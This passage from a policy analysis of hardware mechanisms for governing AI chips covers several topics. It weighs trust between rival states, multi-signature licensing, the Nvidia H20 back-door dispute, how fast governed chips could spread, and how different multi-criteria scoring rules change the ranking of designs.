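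| Factory, in A or an ally | Add a back door to chips bound for B | Put weak meters in A's own chips | Send A a batch with faulty checks |
| Key holder | Forge replies that make B seem to have moved its chips | In A, stop B's chips by refusing licences; in B, license forbidden work | In either state, block a rule that the other needs |
| Server operator | In A, accuse B falsely; in B, clear chips that have moved | In A, cut off the service during a crisis | Deliver updates to one side late |
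| Rule-setter | Demand enough precision to reveal military sites | Attach unrelated political demands to licences | Restrict a type of chip or model that mainly B uses |
| Auditor | Spy during site visits, or cover for its own side | Cover for chips that run without licences | Learn how the seals work and help its own state break them |

The hardware is the same in both tables, but state B has no court that can punish the designer. It can only refuse the chips or leave the agreement.

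Location verification gives A the least power over B, because a false reading leads to an accusation rather than a shutdown. That advantage disappears if a chip locks itself whenever it fails the check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes such a version, in which the owner of the timing servers would have some control over where chips could run but could not single out individual devices.

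### Open designs and sampled chips

An open-source design lets B's engineers look for back doors themselves. Aarne and Petrie point to existing projects such as OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust. But engineers can read a design and still miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

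The proposed remedy is for rivals to review or create the design together and justify every choice, so that a choice with no good reason stands out. This should work better for software and circuit logic than for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less established science and engineers can't prove its correctness as they sometimes can for code.

An open design also does not show that the finished chips match it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. As with inspections for tampering, the chance of catching an attack depends on its scale. If a factory has added 1,000 bad devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. It rises above 99% with 5,000 bad devices and falls below 10% with 100. A single bad device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and the chance that the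 sample includes it is only one in 1,000.

These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every bad device they examine. Imaging the circuits in detail is the most reliable test, but it is expensive, so Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to image only some of the sampled devices. If 1,000 devices had a flaw that only imaging reveals, and inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled devices, their chance of finding the flaw would fall from 63% to below 10%.

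Other precautions make the attack less useful. An independent laboratory could test the devices, and each customer could receive a random selection, so that a state could not easily direct a bad batch to itself. Neither precaution helps if the back door is in the approved design, because every sampled chip will match the design.

### Hardware from both sides

If two rival blocs cannot agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock unless both processors gave the same output, so a back door in one could not produce a false approval on its own. Other countries could also trust the device, provided the two blocs did not collude.

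However, both sides would still have to trust whatever protects the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. In one of their examples, duplication raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, adding $1,500 to a $30,000 chip.

Duplicate processors also make it easier to shut a device down. Either bloc could build a processor whose output stops matching the other's when it receives a hidden signal, which would lock the device. The arrangement is therefore better suited to states that mainly fear cheating than to states that mainly fear losing their chips.

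Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie doubt this would work for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

The mutually verified data centre in *Verification for International AI Governance* would also reduce how much hardware rivals have to trust. The scheme adds only narrow-purpose verification devices to ordinary data centres, so inspectors could concentrate on far fewer machines. But the states would still have to agree on where to put the shared data centre, since its host would control the surrounding territory and probably the power supply. One option in that report is neutral ground.

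### The sovereignty objection

If a foreign government can disable the chips that a country's companies and researchers depend on, it can use that power to coerce the country. It may never have to act, because the threat alone could influence a trade dispute or a military crisis. Ansari lists sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through computing hardware. Better tamper protection strengthens this objection, because it makes it harder for the country to remove foreign control from its chips.

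Aarne and Petrie's main response is to spread the power among several governments. A chip would accept a licence from any one of a group of major states, so all of them would have to refuse before it stopped. More generally, suppose that *n* governments can sign licences and a chip needs *k* signatures. Any *k* governments can keep it running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by refusing. With five governments, the choices include:

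| Signatures needed | Governments that can together license a forbidden use | Governments that can together stop a lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so increasing protection against shutdowns reduces protection against cheating. The middle column also shows how many governments' keys a thief would have to steal to issue licences.

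Two rival states have no middle option between requiring both signatures, which lets each state stop the other's chips, and requiring only one, which lets each license its own forbidden work. The single-signature version is still useful against smugglers and other outsiders, but it can't hold the two states to a treaty. It also gives only limited protection to a small country outside the group, whose chips depend on at least one major state being willing to keep signing.

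Changing the guarantee processor's rules poses a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie would require every approving state to sign each change, so that a majority could not target one member. Each update would expire after a period such as three months, so that owners could not keep running old rules. But then one state could demand concessions from the others by threatening not to sign the next update. A state would gain most from this if it had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips.

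Letting a majority extend the current rules would remove that single veto, but if three states had to approve rules, two could still threaten the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest numbering every update and extension in a way that prevents conflicting signatures, but leave the details to further research.

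They also propose a minimum set of computations that a chip would always allow, such as any work on a small enough cluster. This would limit the harm from a shutdown, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Major states would probably still object to losing the ability to develop the most advanced AI.

Finally, Aarne and Petrie argue that governments will adopt such a system only if they think AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they will impose some form of oversight anyway. Shared control might then be better than control by one country. This argument is a good answer to a state that expects oversight, but not to one that doubts the danger or expects to make its own chips.

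Shared control may be meant to allow shutdowns rather than prevent them. Aarne and Petrie also discuss giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI hardware, so that states that have fallen behind can press the leader to slow down or share its technology. Those who object to chip governance on sovereignty grounds fear this kind of bargaining.

### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and China's internet regulator then summoned the company. The regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. That August, Nvidia published a statement in English and Chinese denying that its chips contained back doors. CPO Magazine thought the statement was addressed at least as much to American lawmakers, who were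 considering mandatory tracking, as to China.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in controls would be permanent flaws that hackers could exploit. Engineers normally layer their defences so that no single weakness can shut down a system, and a kill switch deliberately creates such a weakness. The company cites the Clipper chip, whose back door damaged users' confidence. It rejects comparisons with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

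This case is strongest against a secret switch with a single key. It is weaker against a published licensing scheme that needs several signatures, although that would still create a way to stop many chips at once. It hardly applies to a mechanism that can only report. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification alone adds no direct power to restrict a chip, and that owners can know what they are verifying and refuse. Nvidia's location service, introduced in 2025, has no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

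However, removing the power to disable chips would probably not have satisfied Beijing. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as back doors. A buyer who can't inspect the firmware or control its updates also has to trust the manufacturer's claim that it contains no kill switch.

Some owners can no longer refuse Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the tool was largely optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and supports audits by the US Commerce Department.

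The tool is software that checks identity and location, so the requirement does not break Nvidia's promise about kill switches. But in 2025 the company defended its software tools by saying that customers knew about them and consented, which is harder to claim for a compulsory tool. The announcement also introduced a team that will work with the intelligence and national security community. This may reassure the US government, but it could worry a buyer in a rival state.

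Nvidia seems to have lost sales because of distrust. Chinese officials blocked domestic technology companies from buying its hardware after security reviews, according to Parameter's *Can New Tracking Software End the $160 Million Smuggling Crisis*. It is hard to say how many sales it lost this way, because China also wanted to develop its own chip industry. Rohlf noted that China had signalled plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024. Still, the dispute suggests that a manufacturer can lose sales over suspicion even when it denies that any hidden mechanism exists.

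Losing even a few buyers can cost more than the overheads engineers usually measure. Suppose a manufacturer makes $20,000 in profit on each chip and a mechanism drives away 5% of its customers. The lost profit is about $1,050 for each chip it still sells. That is about twice the $530 that a 1% slowdown would cost the chip's owner over three years in the earlier example.

### Why trust has no score of its own

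Most schemes use readiness grades, which do not measure trust. RAND's working paper on verifying international agreements includes criteria for security and confidentiality. These overlap with trust but do not show who must be honest.

Whether the trust a mechanism requires is acceptable depends on who is using it. Offline licensing may be acceptable when a US agency licenses an American company but unacceptable when the same agency licenses a Chinese one, so a single trust score that averaged the two cases would describe neither accurately.

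Leaving trust out of readiness grades also has a drawback, though, because the grades then don't reflect whether foreign buyers would accept a mechanism. Licensing gets the same grade whether one government or five can sign the licenses, although this may decide whether a state accepts the chips. If engineers finished a working off-switch, its grade would rise even if no foreign buyer had become more willing to accept it.

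An assessor could instead name the parties and report two numbers: the fewest parties whose failure would allow a violation, and the fewest whose failure would stop lawful work. With a single licence issuer, both numbers are one. If a chip needs signatures from three of five governments, both rise to three, but only if no designer or factory can bypass the licences. A designer who could hide both a bypass and a stop command would reduce both numbers to one.

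## Can it be added to existing chips, and how long until it covers enough of them?

Even a mechanism that every party trusts has no effect until enough chips have it. A manufacturer can update chips already in use or change chips it has not yet shipped. A data-centre owner can add a device to the server or the building. Otherwise, the mechanism can't be deployed until a new chip is designed. Petrie and Aarne, who divide the options slightly differently, find that the fastest changes depend most on security features the hardware already has.

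### Which design can take which route

The table gives the fastest plausible route for each design. Most designs also have a stronger version that would need a new chip.

| Design | Fastest route | Existing hardware it relies on | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Update to chips in use | A signing key in the chip and a network connection | New chip with a better-protected key |
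| TEE workload attestation | Software on chips in use that support confidential computing | TEEs in the AI chip and the server's main processor | New chip that resists physical attack |
| Offline licensing | Update to chips in use | Secure boot, rollback protection and performance counters | New chip with its own security module |
| Bandwidth limit (fixed set) | Change to unshipped chips, if firmware can control the links | The fast links and their firmware | New chip with the limit in its circuits |
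| Guarantee processor | Add-on in the server | A network card, management module or spare slot | New chip with the processor built in |
| Embedded off-switch | New chip design | None | The same |

A regulator can't add licensing to existing chips without the manufacturer, because secure boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. The owner must also install the update, and a smuggler has no reason to do so. Licensing can force owners to accept later updates, but only on chips that received the first one. Firmware is also vulnerable to some physical attacks. If a chip lacks the right protection, briefly changing the voltage while it checks the signature can make it accept unsigned code.

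Software for workload attestation needs less help from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using existing TEEs to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. These records can support a developer's claims, but the developer can still run other software without producing any records.

The same firmware is much more useful on chips that have not yet shipped, because the manufacturer can install it before delivery. CNAS suggests starting with licences on exports already planned to places with a high risk of smuggling.

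rebuilding.tech proposes much faster dates for its conditional export controls. Chips could qualify for easier export if they supported location checks from 60 days after the rule appeared, or if they could be throttled through licences or bandwidth limits from 10 months. These are the dates on which manufacturers could first apply, so they do not predict when a secure version would be ready. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years for location tracking covers designing and deploying the whole system.

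An add-on suits the guarantee processor because a company other than the chip's designer could make it. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for this, which carries the traffic between servers. Amazon already uses its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so replacing the card is practical. The server's management module would be easier to replace, but the main data does not pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

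A device in a spare expansion slot could read the AI chip's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing this. Unless Nvidia changed its system, an owner would have to choose between this add-on and a trusted execution environment (TEE), even though each seems easy to retrofit on its own.

The off-switch can't be added to existing chips, because its circuits must sit inside the logic they control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers, advises organisations to approach chipmakers while they are still planning a chip's architecture. Hardware security features take years to develop, and a customer who asks later can't influence the design.

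### From research to mass production

Deploying a new chip takes four stages: research, chip design, production, and spread among the chips in use. Published estimates of how long this takes usually combine some of these stages.

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop sufficiently secure mechanisms in 18 months to 4 years, with tamper protection as the main difficulty. Ansari, citing CNAS, adds another 4 years before enough chips would carry them. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari gives as "6 to 8+". Petrie and Aarne allow 1–4 years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7–3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old one in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years.

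The CNAS estimate counts from when leading firms make a serious effort, so the nearly three years since it was made do not mean the work is nearly finished. Petrie and Aarne's range similarly counts from when the manufacturer begins active work. They call the design part of it rough because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. According to some of their sources, a major change takes three years from design to release.

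It is even harder to estimate how long the research will take. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready within one to three years. They estimate most of the other work on the guarantee processor in person-years, but doubling the staff would not halve the time because the projects depend on one another. For example, engineers can't fully test automatic checks until they have a reliable record of what the chip computed.

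A new generation of chips also takes time to replace the old one in sales. In the third quarter of 2022, the H100 supplied only about 8% of the computing power in Nvidia's AI chip sales, according to quarterly estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The H100 and the H800, a version for China, together supplied about 70% two quarters later and 92% after a year. A mechanism introduced with a new generation might therefore be missing from many of the chips sold in its first year.

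### Spread through the installed stock

Suppose that installed computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, that every new chip carries the mechanism, and that owners retire nothing. If the stock is *S* when the first governed chips appear, it is *Sg*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years, and *S* of that is still ungoverned. The governed share is therefore

1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

| Annual growth factor *g* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Years to reach 90% |
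|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 41% | 65% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 3.3 |
| 2.6 | 62% | 85% | 98% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 99% | 2.1 |

The upper part of this range fits recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Its *Data Insights* later reported, on 18 November 2026, that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, governed chips would make up 90% of the stock in less than two and a half years. The four years that Ansari takes from CNAS would therefore be fairly cautious.

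Another common figure measures growth in chip sales rather than in the total stock. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. The stock would eventually grow at the same rate if sales kept growing at that rate. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

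The governed share of chips depends on how fast sales grow after governed chips go on sale, which may not be until the 2030s. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the current pace can last past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Suppose sales had been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and levelled off just as governed chips went on sale. The previous year's sales would make up 60% of the existing stock, so four more years at that level would add 2.4 times the existing stock. Governed chips would then make up 2.4/3.4, or about 71%, of the total, compared with 97% if growth had continued.

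The formula also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60% of the total computing power in Epoch AI's data. If only Nvidia adopted a mechanism and kept that share of new sales, the governed share would level off at about 60%, however fast the stock grew.

### The chips that stay ungoverned

A high governed share can be misleading, because adding governed chips lowers the ungoverned share without reducing the number of ungoverned chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million. A three-month delay in governing new chips can therefore add more ungoverned computing power from a single supplier than the largest known data centre contains.

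Whether old chips without the mechanism matter depends on the goal. If a treaty limits only the largest training runs, old chips become less of a threat over time, because the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If the aim is to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, old chips could become more dangerous as better algorithms let developers do more with them. Owners will eventually retire most old chips, but anyone trying to avoid the rules would have a reason to keep them running.

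Retrofits are valuable because they reduce the ungoverned stock directly. If an update reaches a fraction *r* of existing chips when governed chips first go on sale, the governed share becomes

1 − (1 − *r*)*g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

At a growth factor of 2.6, updating half the existing chips raises the share of chips covered after one year from 62% to 81%, the same gain as starting about nine months earlier. But an earlier start only helps with chips that have not yet been sold, so only a later update can reach chips made years ago.

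Average coverage worldwide can also be high while coverage is low in the places where a regulator most needs it. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofits may be especially important in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. Those countries might keep using older chips for longer, so a mechanism could cover 90% of the world's computing power but far less of theirs.

### The 2027 goal and the manufacturing window

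Petrie and Aarne wanted the guarantee processor to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Companies were planning to build many data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers might keep using that hardware afterwards. The goal now looks out of reach for a processor built into the AI chip. An early prototype measured power use, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

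The proposed research programme would also finish too late. IFP recommends spending about $30 million over three years to develop a mature prototype, which industry would then turn into a product. A programme that began in January 2027 would deliver that prototype around the end of 2029.

Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A chip design started now is unlikely to be ready by then, so a guarantee processor could be used there only as an add-on. A simple tamper-evident enclosure might be possible sooner, and Petrie and Aarne note that data centres typically already have cameras running 24 hours a day.

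The effect of the missed deadline depends on how fast the computing power in use grows. If it keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, chips installed by the end of 2027 will make up about 6% of the total three years later. At a factor of 1.3, they will make up 46%. The case for the 2027 deadline is therefore strongest if a long slowdown follows the current building boom.

Ansari compares the development times with how long governments will be able to require the mechanisms in nearly all advanced chips. They can do so only while a few companies in a few allied countries make those chips. Ansari sketches two scenarios for when this leverage might erode, one around 2032 and the other around 2036. The earlier date assumes that more countries learn to make advanced chips and that developers learn to train large models on hardware spread across many locations.

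If serious work began in December 2026 and took 5.5 to 8 years, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even the fastest schedule would barely meet the earlier deadline, while the slowest would beat the later one by at least a year. Ansari's conclusion that there is almost no margin for delay therefore holds in the pessimistic scenario but is too strong in the optimistic one. Both deadlines are also much less certain than they look, because they depend on China's industrial progress and on training methods that are still changing.

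Governments could save time by requiring the hardware before they agree on how to use it. CNAS points out that security features could be built into chips and activated later. A later treaty could then take effect without waiting another four years for chips with these features to spread. However, buyers in the H20 dispute suspected that the chips contained a dormant control, so this approach would work much better if outsiders could inspect the feature and knew who could switch it on.

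### When a rating goes out of date

A readiness rating can become outdated much faster than the hardware does. In April 2026, Ansari gave TEE workload attestation a low rating, partly on the grounds that confidential computing could not cover several AI chips at once. Ansari took this from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, which added that Nvidia had suggested including this support in its next generation. The Blackwell benchmarks show that the support now exists, at least within one server.

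Other reasons for the low rating remain, including slow transfers between protected servers and weak resistance to physical attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds that Blackwell's protection depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor. Attestation should now be rated near-term for a job on one server whose owner cooperates, but still requiring R&D for a large cluster whose owner may cheat.

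Ansari's near-term rating for software-based location tracking may also be too low when owners cooperate, because Nvidia's location tool already appears to be a deployed product. However, that is little evidence of whether the tool would detect tampering by an owner.

Ratings can also become too generous. The cheap attacks of 2025, for example, made any tamper-resistance rating that relied on TEEs too high. A rating would be easier to correct if it included a date and the specific fact it depends on, such as "no support for several chips".

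### What TRLs say about time

TRLs make ratings somewhat easier to check, because moving up the scale requires evidence such as a working prototype. They also help set research targets that are much clearer than "medium feasibility". IFP, for example, aims for TRL 5–6, which requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment.

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) measure maturity rather than time, so moving up a level can take any amount of time. Moving from TRL 3 to 4 might take a small team a few months, while moving from 6 to 7 might require a chipmaker to redesign a product. A mechanism's level also depends on the setting in which it is assessed. A trusted execution environment can be at level 9 for protecting a cloud customer's data but at a much lower level for a treaty under which the machine's owner is the suspected attacker.

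The scale also leaves out the last stage, spread. Ansari puts hardware-enforced licensing and the off-switch in the same tier, yet a weaker version of licensing could reach existing chips through firmware. Suppose both mechanisms were ready on the same day, and the firmware update immediately brought licensing to half of the world's installed computing power while the off-switch covered almost none. If total computing power grew 2.6-fold a year and every new chip carried both mechanisms, licensing would reach 90% coverage after about 1.7 years and the off-switch after about 2.4. In practice, the off-switch would also start later, because it needs a new chip.

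## How does the way criteria are combined change the ranking?

An assessment that uses several criteria needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change which design ranks first. For example, a firmware licence may reach old chips quickly but be easy to break, while a sealed guarantee processor may be strong but years away. Ranking the two requires deciding how far speed can make up for weak security. Most published schemes avoid this decision by grading readiness alone.

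A weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Minimum thresholds remove every design that falls below a set level on any criterion, however well it scores on the others. Dominance, the most cautious rule, removes a design only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

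All three rules appear in *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual that Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009) wrote for the British government. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has since replaced it with a shorter guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024).

### A worked example

The scores below are illustrative and come from no study. They run from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

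| Design | Tamper resistance | Low cost | Privacy | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Firmware offline licensing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Guarantee processor | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With equal weights, location verification comes first with an average of 3.0, ahead of offline licensing (2.75) and the guarantee processor (2.5). If tamper resistance gets half the weight and the other criteria share the rest equally, the guarantee processor leads with 3.0, followed by offline licensing (2.5) and location verification (2.33).

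To find where the lead changes, let *w* be the weight on tamper resistance, so that each of the other criteria has a weight of (1 − *w*)/3. The totals are then:

- Location verification: 11/3 − 8*w*/3
- Offline licensing: 3 − *w*
- Guarantee processor: 2 + 2*w*

Location verification and the guarantee processor tie when *w* = 5/14, or about 0.36. At that weight, a point of tamper resistance counts five-thirds as much as a point on any other criterion. A regulator who thinks it should count twice as much would therefore choose the guarantee processor, while one who thinks it should count one and a half times as much would choose location verification.

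If the regulator requires a score of at least 2 on every criterion, only offline licensing remains, because location verification fails on tamper resistance and the guarantee processor fails on cost and speed. Yet no value of *w* ranks offline licensing first, and it ranks last when *w* is between 1/3 and 0.4, a range that includes the point where the top-ranked mechanism changes.

Changing the other weights doesn't help offline licensing either. Adding two-thirds of location verification's scores to one-third of the guarantee processor's gives 2, 3, 3.33 and 3, which equals offline licensing on three criteria and beats it on privacy. So whatever the weights, at least one of these two designs must score at least as high as offline licensing. An all-round design may therefore never rank first outright under a weighted sum, even when it is the only one without a serious weakness.

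The dominance rule removes none of the three mechanisms. Location verification is cheaper and faster than offline licensing but easier to tamper with, and the guarantee processor is the strongest but also the slowest and most expensive. The rule would remove a weaker licensing scheme that scored 1, 3, 3 and 3, because location verification equals or beats it on every criterion. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to agree on weights, but *Multi-criteria analysis* says that dominance is rare in practice, so the rule usually leaves most of the choice unresolved.

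Which designs pass a threshold depends heavily on where it is set. A minimum of 1 on every criterion would keep all three designs, and a minimum of 3 would remove them all. The threshold is less arbitrary if it follows from the policy goal. A treaty whose members might attack their own chips could require at least 3 for tamper resistance, which only the guarantee processor achieves. A rule against smuggling that has to work soon could require at least 3 for speed, which would leave location verification and offline licensing. The regulator could then use weights to choose between the remaining designs. The British guide recommends a similar order, in which officials first drop any option that fails a minimum standard and then weigh criteria only if no remaining option is clearly best.

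### Equal weights are not neutral

The guide recommends *swing weighting*, in which people weight each criterion by how much the difference between its worst and best options matters to them, rather than only by how important the criterion sounds. In the guide's example, a family buying a car may care about safety more than anything else, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one they buy.

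In the worked example, the designs differ by only one point on privacy but by three on each of the other criteria. Analysts often rescale such scores so that the worst option on each criterion gets 0 and the best gets 100. If they then apply equal weights, location verification and the guarantee processor tie at 50, and offline licensing gets about 42. Location verification loses its lead because a one-point difference in privacy now counts as much as a three-point difference in tamper resistance.

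Rescaling would not have changed the ranking if the analysts had adjusted the weights to match. Equal weights on the original scale are equivalent to weights of 10% for privacy and 30% for each of the other criteria on the new scale. To judge a result based on "equal weights", readers therefore also need to know how each criterion was scaled.

### Grades that only give an order

High, Medium and Low are *ordinal* grades, which put mechanisms in order without showing how far apart they are. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains that weights are valid only if the scores also measure strength of preference. Anyone who adds up ordinal grades assumes that every step between grades is the same size.

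If the scores from 0 to 4 show only an order, an analyst could equally write them as 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6. With equal weights, the averages become 4.75 for offline licensing, 4.5 for location verification and 3.5 for the guarantee processor. Offline licensing now comes first, as it does whenever the step from 1 to 2 is worth more than twice the step from 3 to 4. Such a difference is quite plausible if a score of 1 means "barely useful" and a score of 2 means "adequate".

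Ranking the designs on each criterion and adding up the ranks gives another order. Location verification has the lowest, and therefore best, total (7.5), but the guarantee processor (8) moves ahead of offline licensing (8.5).

TRLs have the same problem, because some steps take far more work than others. Even so, the guide for economic cases includes them among the measures that analysts can convert to a score out of 100 in equal steps. The Government Analysis Function has a better method: asking decision-makers how much they value each level. In its example of a crisis response service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

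The best-known criticism of ordinal tables is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix rates a hazard by combining a grade for its frequency with a grade for its severity. Cox shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which the matrix in a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

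A risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a random ranking would when the most frequent hazards tend to be the least severe. Suppose a matrix grades likelihood and harm as "low" below 0.5 and "high" otherwise, with harm measured as a fraction of the maximum. One attack on a chip has a likelihood of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35, so it gets two low grades. Another has a likelihood of 0.7 and a harm of 0.05, so it gets one high grade and one low. The matrix ranks the second attack as the greater risk, although its expected harm is 0.035, compared with 0.14 for the first.

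Chip mechanisms also often rate well on some criteria and poorly on others, because stronger designs tend to be slower and more expensive. Cox's worst-case result does not apply directly to these ratings, since it concerns likelihood multiplied by severity rather than a weighted sum. But the same loss of detail occurs, because a three-step scale can't distinguish a mechanism that narrowly misses a grade from one that misses it by years.

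### Counting the same thing twice

Each design in the worked example has the same score for cost as for speed, possibly because both depend mainly on whether the design needs new hardware. If so, equal weights base half the total on that one fact. Merging the two criteria raises the guarantee processor's average to 3.0, ahead of the other two designs at 2.67 each. Each of the three designs has now come first in a ranking with equal weights.

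Whether to merge the criteria depends on whether each matters in its own right. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests imagining two options that differ on only one of them. If two mechanisms cost the same but one would be ready three years sooner, a regulator would surely prefer the faster one. Speed therefore has value apart from cost, so both criteria should stay. According to the newer guide, too, correlated scores alone are not a reason to remove a criterion. Adding Ansari's overlapping grades for feasibility and policy fit would be a clearer case of double counting.

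The Government Analysis Function would keep cost out of the weighted sum and compare it with the total benefit at the end. In the example, the average of the three remaining criteria is again 3.0 for the guarantee processor and 2.67 for the others. Location verification is then a better choice than offline licensing because it gives the same benefit for less money. The regulator still has to decide whether the guarantee processor's extra benefit is worth its price, but can now discuss that price in dollars.

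A weighted sum can't account for some links between criteria, whatever the weights. Deploying a mechanism early is worth little if every owner can defeat it, so the value of speed depends on tamper resistance. A weighted sum ignores this and gives location verification full credit for speed, however easy it is to defeat. *Multi-criteria analysis* compares the problem to a trifle, which people enjoy for its proportions of jelly, custard and sponge rather than for the total amount. One remedy is to give credit for speed only to mechanisms that meet a minimum level of tamper resistance. Another is to replace both criteria with a single one, such as the number of years until a mechanism that resists a specified attacker is in wide use.

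### Uncertain scores

A total of 3.0 doesn't show whether engineers have attacked a finished device or only read about a proposed one. The guarantee processor's 4 for tamper resistance would be a forecast, since nobody has built the full design. When tamper resistance has half the weight, lowering that score to 3 would tie the guarantee processor with offline licensing, and lowering it to 2 would put it last.

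The threshold result is just as fragile. Offline licensing is the only design that passes the minimum of 2. If location verification scored 2 for tamper resistance instead of 1, it would also pass and would dominate offline licensing, so there would be no reason to choose offline licensing.

*Sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other plausible scores and weights. In an example from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The example also shows, apparently by accident, that a single score can change the result. One of C's scores is 40 in an earlier table but 80 in the calculation. With a score of 40, A would have won under both sets of weights.

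An analyst can also test every possible set of weights. In the worked example, location verification comes first in about 66% of them, the guarantee processor in about 34%, and offline licensing in none. These percentages are not the chances that each design is best, because regulators do not choose weights at random. An export-control agency and a treaty inspector might each have good reasons to choose weights that put different designs first.

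The Government Analysis Function describes a more rigorous method that replaces each uncertain score with a range of probabilities, but says that analysts rarely use it for this type of decision. For chips that nobody has built, those probabilities would be mostly guesswork. A simple range such as "2 to 4", with a reason for each end, would be easier to defend.

### Mechanisms that work together

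A regulator may want several of these designs, but a ranking treats them as alternatives. The rankings above compare guarantee processors with location checks, although *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists location checks among the uses of a guarantee processor.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the guarantee processor as one layer among several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. This is a sensible way to use a device that nobody has tested against serious attackers. But the paper goes too far in arguing that the other layers cannot be verified without hardware. Three of the six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely on people rather than chips or monitoring devices.

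That study also defines a layer as a set of mechanisms that together complete every task verification requires, with one mechanism for each task. Inspecting chips to confirm that nobody has moved them to a secret data centre, for instance, completes only one task. Individual scores don't show whether other mechanisms can do the same task. A mechanism with mediocre scores may be essential if no other can do its task, while one with excellent scores adds only a backup if another already does it.

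Analysts also cannot work out a combination's score from its parts' scores alone, because it depends on how the parts are combined. Suppose an authority issues licences only to chips that pass a location check. An attacker can either fake the location or defeat the meter that enforces the licence, so the combination is only as strong as its weaker part, and its tamper resistance in the worked example would be 1. But if the authority investigates whenever the location or the licence record looks suspicious, the attacker has to fool both checks, and the combination should score at least 2.

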